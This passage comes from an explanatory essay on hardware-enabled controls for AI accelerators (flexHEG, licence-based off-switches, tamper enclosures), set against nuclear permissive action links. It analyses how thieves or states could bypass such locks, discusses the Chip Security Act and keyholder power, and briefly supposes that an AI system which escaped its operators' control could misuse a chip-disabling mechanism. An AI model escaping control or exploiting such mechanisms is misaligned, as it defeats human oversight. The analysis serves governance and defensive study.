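or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie says that an attacker would have to disable the majority of the blocks. If half are enough, the chance rises to about 1 in 150.

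The result is very sensitive to the invented success rate:

| Chance that one alteration succeeds | Chance of altering all 10,000 blocks | Chance of altering 5,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 1 in 10⁴⁴ | about 1 in 10²² |
| 99.9% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 99.99% | 37% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 90% | 95% |

An attacker who cut their failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would go from almost certain failure overall to a reasonable chance of success.

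The attacker would also do much better if the chip could survive a few mistakes. If each alteration succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, he makes ten mistakes on average in 10,000 alterations. His chance of success is 1 in 22,000 if the chip tolerates no mistakes, but about 58 per cent if it still does useful work with up to ten damaged spots. Petrie assumes that any broken part makes the whole computation faulty. This may be too strict, since manufacturers commonly sell large chips with some faulty sections switched off. A designer would have to stop the attacker from also switching off the sections he damaged.

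Even so, an attacker who unlocks one chip gains only that chip, because he can't copy it and has to start again with the next. Losing one chip this way hardly matters, although losing one warhead would be a disaster. Petrie's main concern is an attacker who wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, perhaps with a secret budget of a billion dollars. At odds of 1 in 150, that attacker would go through about 1.5 million chips. If each chip needed 10,000 alterations and each alteration took a minute, one chip would take a week and 10,000 chips would take about 190 years of machine time.

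### What happens if the blocks share a flaw

Multiplying the odds makes sense only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. If all 10,000 have the same design, a timing error that wrongly raises the allowance would affect every block on every chip of that type, and the attacker would not have to alter anything. This is a common-cause failure, like a flaw that opens both strong links in a warhead.

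Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the design contains a flaw of this kind and that an attacker finds it. His overall chance of success is then at least 1 per cent, about 220 times the 1 in 22,000 chance of altering every block. Doubling the number of blocks would cut that smaller chance to about 1 in 490 million, but his overall chance would still be at least 1 per cent, so adding blocks helps very little if a shared flaw is even slightly plausible. The flaw would also unlock all the chips at once, so needing 10,000 of them would no longer hinder him.

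Petrie lists flaws shared between blocks as one possible route of attack and proposes two main defences. The first is to keep the blocks small enough for people to audit and for engineers to prove mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. The second is to put several kinds of block on each chip, designed independently and relying on different assumptions. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, some would use a different type of cryptography, and others would use no cryptography and only compare part of a long secret that the block shares with the authoriser. Petrie estimates that this last type would still withstand about a year of guessing after five years of use.

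Variety helps if the designs are independent. Two designs that each had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw would then both fail 1 time in 10,000, but Brewer warned warhead designers about assuming independence. Two teams may start from the same published circuit, use the same design software or misunderstand the same specification. The secret-sharing block also lacks one of the main design's advantages, because it stores something worth extracting.

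An attacker who steals the authoriser's private key can sign a genuine licence for every block that trusts the key, without needing to exploit a flaw. In the terms used for PALs, this is picking the lock rather than bypassing it.

### Destroying and integrating

The enclosure in the flexHEG proposal is mainly a means of destruction in response to tampering. By itself, it would resemble a warhead with an active protection system but no PAL. The guarantee processor adds a permission check if it is configured to block unauthorised work. An interlock puts that check on the path the data must take, which makes the complete system fairly similar to a later-generation PAL behind its protective skin.

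Petrie's off-switch relies on integration. A chip without a licence stops working but is undamaged, and it starts again as soon as a valid licence arrives. The basic design is largely passive, because it doesn't have to detect an attacker or destroy a part. Any damage comes from the attacker's own mistakes, much as a thief might ruin a watch by trying to remove one of its gears.

Petrie suggests adding ordinary secure enclosures as an extra defence. An intruder would then have to get through the enclosure undetected before starting on the blocks.

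### Repairs, false alarms and lost keys

Data-centre hardware breaks often, and a sealed enclosure makes repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators could have up to 11 hardware interruptions a year, although a restart may fix some and others may come from equipment outside the rack.

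Sealing each chip separately would limit the loss when one fails, but the enclosure would have to fit that particular chip and its cooling. A larger enclosure holding many chips is quicker to design, but it gives an attacker more surface to work on and access to all the chips once he is inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so that the rest can keep working after a few fail. Their rough guess is that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily, and 5 per cent if regulations required it.

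A false alarm does more lasting damage to a chip than to a warhead, because nobody can reassemble a chip with a million blown antifuses. An owner could still tolerate isolated false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of destroying itself in a false alarm, the owner would lose about ten a year, far fewer than would fail from ordinary faults. A power failure or cooling fault that set off every enclosure in the building would do far more damage.

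An off-switch built from many blocks has more parts that can fail. If each block had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of failing in a way that stops the chip, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping each year. Petrie accepts that a flawed block could stop legitimate work, but argues that chips already contain many third-party circuits whose designers manage the same risk.

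All the chips would stop if the authoriser lost its signing keys, because nobody could issue new licences. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup gives thieves another chance to steal the keys. He therefore suggests requiring several parties to sign together. If any three of five signatures make a licence valid, the system survives the loss of two keys, and a thief has to steal three. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. If only the connection fails, licences that last several days would give the operator time to restore it or to carry the data by hand.

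Longer licences weaken control, however. With a licence that lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

The nonces also create a less obvious conflict with efforts to keep weights from leaking. Petrie estimates that about 10 kilobytes of data has to leave each chip, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. A data centre that requested licences daily for 100,000 chips would therefore send out between 1 and 16 gigabytes a day. The strict cap discussed earlier for a two-terabyte model was about 1.1 gigabytes a day for all purposes. Nonces also look random, as encrypted data does, so an inspector couldn't easily tell whether data was hidden among them. Petrie acknowledges the concern for data centres with no outside connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that one-way links could bring licences in without letting data out, but the nonces would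 still have to go out.

### Who could switch the chips off

Petrie and colleagues keep tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor to stop an enemy from triggering the enclosures remotely. The guarantee processor receives updates and messages from outside, so someone may eventually find a way to misuse it. If it could also blow the fuses, one software flaw might let an enemy destroy every accelerator in a country. With the two separate, an attacker has to reach each enclosure physically.

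This separation covers destroying the chips but not stopping them. The proposal also allows for guarantee processors that block the chip unless it installs an approved update about every three months, and Petrie's blocks stop whenever licences stop. Whoever controls the approvals can therefore halt the chips by doing nothing. The chips remain intact, so the halt is reversible, but a hospital or an army that depends on them might still be harmed while they are stopped.

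Chipmakers object strongly to such devices. Nvidia, which sells most of the accelerators used for AI, argued in 2025 that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent vulnerability. The company said that hackers and hostile governments could exploit it and that foreign customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. A system of licences creates a small set of keys whose theft or misuse would affect every chip at once, and no such target exists today.

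Supporters of hardware controls answer that the design can limit the danger. Petrie's security requirements include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work or extract data. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole flexHEG design so that customers could look for back doors, and would require several major states to approve any rule. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also recommend approval by multiple parties wherever a tool for checking compliance can also enforce it. Built-in controls have some precedent. Petrie and Aarne note that many Intel processors already contain a separate management engine, whose design is secret, with anti-theft and licensing functions.

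Another safeguard is a basic mode that no authority can revoke. If the chip's licence expired, it would slow down instead of stopping. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the basic mode is generous, the lock restrains nobody, and if it is very slow, the owner is hardly better off than with a chip that has stopped working. Nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in that mode either.

These answers deal better with theft and secret misuse than with keyholders openly using their power to disable chips. Requiring three signatures out of five reassures a country that holds one of the keys or trusts those who do, but the system is still a kill switch for a customer whose government is in a dispute with all five keyholders. Better engineering therefore won't remove the political part of the objection.

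Customers would also have to check that the chips match the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample and imaging the circuits, which would probably expose a change made to many chips but could easily miss one made to a few. Petrie and Aarne expect deep integration to make a lock harder to remove but also harder to audit. Blocks scattered throughout a secret commercial design would be harder for outsiders to examine than a separate guarantee processor. PAL designers never faced this tradeoff, because the people who had to trust the lock could see the secret drawings.

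### How long it would take to replace unprotected chips

A lock built into new accelerators does not affect the ones already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the previous generation would then remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. If one had started in January 2027, protected chips would displace unprotected ones some time between late 2030 and late 2034.

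The first part of the estimate is rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The second part assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, old chips will remain competitive for longer.

Older chips without the protection could also remain in use after newer ones displace them. Petrie and Aarne report that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and nobody retired a chip, those that existed when the protected generation came out would still provide about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. That might be too little to train a competitive new model, but it would be plenty for running stolen ones.

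Options that could be deployed sooner give less protection. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that uses security features accelerators already have, but he now considers it vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point. Petrie and Aarne also outline a $10 million to $100 million programme to fit existing accelerators with a guarantee processor in the network card and an enclosure that shows tampering. They think this could be deployed in two to four years if integration goes smoothly. The design prioritises evidence of tampering over a destructive response to it, so it would be better at checking past use than at restricting future use.

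Little of this hardware exists. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption, which could help identify what the chip is doing but can't stop it. Petrie's off-switch paper presents a design and analyzes possible attacks, but doesn't include a manufactured chip or a test against real attackers. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements, and they listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the open problems. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they can't say what it would cost per device. The cost per device matters because an attack that is affordable against one bank module may not be affordable against 10,000 accelerators.

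### What the Chip Security Act asks for

American legislation has so far focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act is a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced accelerators, mainly to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The report describes the bill as light regulation that does not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown and that accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

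Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* gives a stricter account of the bill, based on a release by the House committee on China. It says the bill makes the Commerce Department require location verification, obliges chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, and orders a study of further safeguards. Both accounts may be right if a company can verify a chip's location without building a tracker into it. Neither describes a requirement that chips disable themselves.

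By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence authorisation act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that revised texts were still circulating at the end of the month and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final act.

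In early December the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill would have the Commerce Department require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The final text was not yet public. Both houses still had to pass the defence act, but Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the bill was likely to become law. Eastland describes a monitoring requirement and does not mention disablement.

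An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected even to this, saying that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. But around the beginning of December, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

Location tracking is a kind of tamper evidence. It can show that a chip is missing or in the wrong country, and officials can then block further sales to the buyer. But the missing chip still works, and a smuggler has little reason to keep running software that reports its position. A location check becomes a lock only if the chip will not run until the check has passed. Petrie and colleagues include this option in their proposal, in which chips would stop working unless they could prove they were near a trusted landmark. The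 check would need the same protection against bypass as any other licence.

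## When the party to be restrained owns the weights or builds the chips

A government that restricts chip exports wants the restriction to hold, and only the smuggler wants it to fail. Nuclear locks rested on the same assumption, that the government imposing them wanted them to work. PALs guarded against allies, thieves and America's own troops. They never restrained the government that paid for them, which also owned the codes, the drawings and the plant that could rebuild a disabled warhead. That government could release the codes whenever it liked, and for decades it chose not to have working PALs on Navy weapons at sea.

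An owner who dislikes a lock but sets its code himself can defeat it without breaking it, by choosing a code that everybody knows, such as eight zeros.

Some proposals for AI need a lock that restrains the AI's owner. A government that wants to use force against its own people has so far needed soldiers and police who will obey, and some of them may refuse. AI-run weapons or police could remove that check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI effectively controls the country. They think hardware guarantees could help preserve a proper chain of command, including civilian control. For example, the systems might need approval from a legislature, a court or another state before they could run. But the government or developer that such a veto must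 restrain may own the weights, the chips or both.

### Shared approval for AI computing

Sastry and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Several parties would share control of the "start switch" for risky training runs, and chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The signers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it. They cited PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that need several authorised people to unlock a weapon.

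Split codes for nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent for a shared veto over AI than they seem. When two officers each know half a code, the arrangement protects their government from either officer, but the government can replace an officer who refuses. A shared veto over AI has to work even when the owner of the weights or chips wants to override it. The other signers must therefore be people the owner can't dismiss, and the owner must have no easy way to get chips without the lock.

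Signers would need to know what they were approving, but the details of a training run may be commercial or military secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing anything else about it.

Later proposals extend shared approval from training a model to using it. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a licence that names a model, a computing budget and a period of validity. The chip enforces the budget without contacting anyone. A regulator, an escrow agent or a set number of representatives would hold the signing key and decide whether to renew the licence. The paper leaves people to judge whether an AI agent has done harm, because a chip can count operations but can't determine, for example, whether an arrest was lawful.

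Aarne and Petrie consider a blunter arrangement between states, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. They don't expect states to do this regularly, but the threat would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

A government might also agree to bind itself for a limited time. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which an owner puts a rule on his chips and can't remove it until a fixed date. Other parties can check that the rule is in place. Owners would promise to renew it well before that date, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

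### Five cases

The strength of an integral lock depends on what the restrained party already has. The table assumes tamper protection works as designed, and its times are rough judgements.

| Who wants to get round the lock | Does bypassing it destroy the capability? | Time to get the capability back |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with one locked chip | Yes, tampering ruins the chip | However long it takes to find an unlocked chip |
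| A military unit with a model tied to its own server | Yes, tampering erases the key to the weights | Out of the unit's reach, but it might install a published model in a day |
| A government with a pre-lock copy and unlocked chips | No | None |
| The same government with only locked chips | Tampering ruins the chips, but the weights survive | Perhaps weeks for a few unlocked servers, probably years for many data centres |
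| A government that can make its own chips | Tampering ruins only the chips it already has | Perhaps months for the first unlocked chips, longer for large numbers |

The military unit comes closest to the situation PALs were designed for, because its government keeps control of the lock and wants it to work. But the unit is also an authorised user, so tying the weights to the server doesn't prevent a mutinous unit from switching the model on. The government would also need to make the unit's permission expire unless somebody outside the unit renewed it.

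In the third case, a lock has nothing to act on. Sastry and colleagues observe that published weights have no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Someone who learns how a bomb works must still obtain fissile material, but a copy of the weights lets its holder skip training, the most expensive step. A developer that trained its own model on its own chips is in the same position as this government.

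Training a model on locked chips from the start could prevent anyone from copying its weights before they are locked. Petrie and colleagues propose that such chips release weights only in encrypted form, for other locked chips to decrypt. This wouldn't help with models that already exist, and Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

If the government has only locked chips, the locks have to provide all the restraint. This is also their hardest test. The most ambitious opponent Petrie considers for his off-switch is a state that has the chips, openly tries to unlock them and may have helped to design or manufacture them. Even if the state failed to unlock them, a small stock of older, unlocked accelerators would let it run its model, though not on the scale a large automated force might require.

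A government that makes chips can leave the lock out of the next batch. Petrie and colleagues accept that no agreement could bind such a state permanently. Aarne and Petrie reply that the state could leave the agreement only gradually, by making unlocked chips again, which would give others a chance to react. They add that no state has the entire supply chain for the most advanced chips within its borders, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

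This advantage may not last. Sastry and colleagues note that a single company performs some steps in the supply chain, but that restricting China's access to chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. On-chip controls would take years to develop and spread, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that by then manufacturing may be too dispersed for anyone to impose them.

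### When a rival builds the lock

A chipmaking state could also stay in the agreement and secretly weaken its own locks. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine about one finished chip in a thousand in great detail. If each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, the chance of catching at least one of m altered chips is

1 − 0.999ᵐ.

The chance of finding at least one altered chip is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them and over 99 per cent if there are 5,000, but less than 10 per cent if there are 100, which would fill about twelve standard servers. Inspection would therefore work much better against a secret data centre than against a government that wanted a few servers for its own use. Aarne and Petrie also suggest distributing chips at random among customers, so that a cheat couldn't easily collect the altered ones, but a government that controlled its own deliveries might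 still be able to.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each build the secure enclosures for the other's chips. Each bloc would then want the enclosures it built to work, as the builders of PALs wanted their locks to work. Aarne and Petrie don't extend this to the guarantee processor, which checks licences, because a hidden flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Instead, they suggest putting two guarantee processors in series, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs.

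### How much delay is enough

Except in the third case, these locks can at least delay anyone trying to bypass them. Delay is a familiar measure in nuclear policy, where *breakout time* means the shortest time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that controls on computing may determine when someone gets a capability rather than whether they do.

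Someone who wants the capability will take the fastest route to it, so

delay = the shortest of (time to defeat the lock, time to rebuild, time to find a substitute).

Suppose defeating a lock would take two years and training a new model would take nine months, but the restrained party could get an adequate substitute within a week. The lock then delays that party by a week, and a stronger lock wouldn't lengthen the delay. Whether a week is enough depends on how quickly others can notice and respond.

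A licence causes no delay while it is still valid. If a government receives a monthly licence and begins a three-day seizure of power the next day, its chips will keep working throughout. The three-month update interval proposed for flexHEGs would be even less useful. A daily licence could interrupt the seizure, but it would also let the keyholders halt every legitimate use within a day.

Aarne and Petrie analyse a slower contest, in which two blocs agree to limit AI development and either might break the agreement to race ahead. A simple version of the calculation sets the value of the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A bloc that breaks the agreement first and then wins 75 per cent of the time can expect

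0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125

if the race carries no risk of catastrophe, so cheating pays. An 11 per cent chance of catastrophe reduces this to about 1 and removes the gain. Aarne and Petrie's own model gives a similar threshold of about 10 per cent. But if a head start raised the cheat's chance of winning to 90 per cent, the simple version would require a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe to deter it.

A lock can increase that head start. Under an agreement that only verifies what each side does, one side can stop complying as soon as it detects the other cheating. If the chips enforce the limits, a state that has secretly learned to bypass them can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. If changing the rules requires every state's signature, the cheating state can also refuse to sign the change that would release its rival. For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think that verification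 alone would probably be more stable, provided it was enough to deal with the risks that led to the agreement. Their argument applies only to rivals that can respond to each other, and not to people living under a government with an automated police force, who have no chips of their own to unlock.

### Whether automated force needs the best model

A government whose best model destroyed itself could switch almost immediately to a published one, such as Kimi K3. If published models were four months behind the best closed ones, it would then have roughly the abilities of the best models from four months earlier. That lag might matter against a rival army with newer models, but it would probably matter much less against unarmed civilians.

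Some kinds of automated force may not need a large general model. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes and took about a hundredth as much computation to train as GPT-4. They conclude that controls on computing couldn't reliably cover the hardware needed to run a few copies of such models. Recognising a vehicle and following a person are also narrow tasks, which a drone may be able to do with a small model on an ordinary chip.

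Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't cover consumer graphics processors or ordinary processors, and leaves open whether they could also be used to break an agreement.

Larger models would be more useful for planning operations or reading a population's messages, but even mass surveillance might not take many accelerators. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each write 5,000 words a day, or about 67 billion tokens a day in total. If one eight-chip server could read an assumed 50,000 tokens a second, 16 servers could read everything. A slower, more careful model might need ten times as many, but even 160 servers would be a small installation, and a government might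 fill it with chips it bought before anyone made locked ones.

Locks on accelerators would therefore restrain a government more if it depended on AI throughout its army and administration than if it needed one capable model for one purpose. Petrie and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they expect flexHEGs to govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power.

### Locking the weapon

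A designer could put the lock in the weapon instead. A government can copy a model overnight, but not a drone's motors, airframe or explosives. If every drone needed a fresh licence to fly, substituting another model wouldn't get around the lock.

The hard part is making the lock integral to the drone. Aarne and Petrie ask how to build a locked AI chip into a weapon so that its owner couldn't easily swap in an unrestricted chip during a war. They leave the question open, and Petrie and colleagues call the problem very difficult. Other states would also have to check that the owner had installed the lock properly, without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

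An immobiliser protects a car only while replacement engine controllers are hard to get, but controllers for small drones are cheap. Suppose a government has 10,000 drones and replacing the locked parts takes two hours for each. Five hundred technicians working ten hours a day would finish in four days. Putting a separate check in each motor's controller would slow them down, but a government with its own drone factory could order motors without the check. A large aircraft should be harder to convert because its flight computers fit only one model.

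Armed forces already build *anti-tamper* protection into some equipment, mainly to stop anyone who captures or buys it from copying the technology, so the maker wants the protection to work. A country that exports armed drones could use a similar lock to restrain its customers, as PALs restrained allies. The lock would be far less effective against the exporting government, which could have its own drones built without it.

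Even an unbreakable lock on a weapon's AI wouldn't stop a person from flying the weapon by remote control, unless the lock also covered the motors or the warhead. It wouldn't stop soldiers from fighting with rifles either. Aarne and Petrie also discuss chips that would shut down if someone used them in a military drone, but they doubt that a chip could detect whether a drone was dropping packages or bombs. A government could therefore use civilian drones if only military ones had locks.

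### The power of the keyholders

The strongest objection to these locks is that they transfer power from one party to another. Sastry and colleagues write that shared approval could spread power, because nobody could start a dangerous project alone, but that it could also give enormous power to each party that holds a veto. A keyholder could use its veto to extract trade concessions or protect its own companies. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control might also misuse a mechanism for disabling chips.

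Supporters usually reply that several parties should share the keys. How well this works depends on how many of them must sign. If there are n keyholders and a licence needs k signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. With five keyholders, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | What a government with one key needs to run its chips |
|---|---|---|
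| 1 | 5 | Nobody else's approval |
| 3 | 3 | Approval from two others |
| 5 | 1 | Approval from all four others |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. This protects users well, because they would lose the use of their chips only if every keyholder refused to license them. But a government that holds a key can license itself, so the scheme doesn't restrain it. Requiring more signatures restrains that government but also gives the other keyholders more power over it, and no threshold avoids this conflict. Three signatures out of five may be a reasonable compromise, but a government with two loyal allies among the keyholders could still license its own chips.

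Other safeguards limit what a keyholder can do. The flexHEG design has no remote trigger for destroying chips. An earlier report on the design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), also rules out secret reporting to the authorities. Owners could inspect everything that left the device and compile updates themselves from published code. As an alternative to forced updates, the report suggests that up-to-date chips could refuse to work with outdated ones. An owner who rejected a new rule would keep a working chip but lose access to some shared computing and models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues doubt that this would persuade enough owners to update.

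The 2024 report also argues that governments could get much of this control by cruder means, such as letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and making those companies monitor their customers. This is a fair reply to someone who worries about their own government, which already has police and courts, but not to a country that would be giving foreign keyholders a new way to halt its computing.

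A government also has to agree to the lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main obstacle to hardware controls. It suggests that chipmakers would gain access to more markets and governments would gain oversight of chips abroad. These benefits might persuade a country to sell locked chips, and a country with no chip industry might accept them because it would otherwise have none. Neither benefit gives a chipmaking country much reason to lock the chips it keeps.
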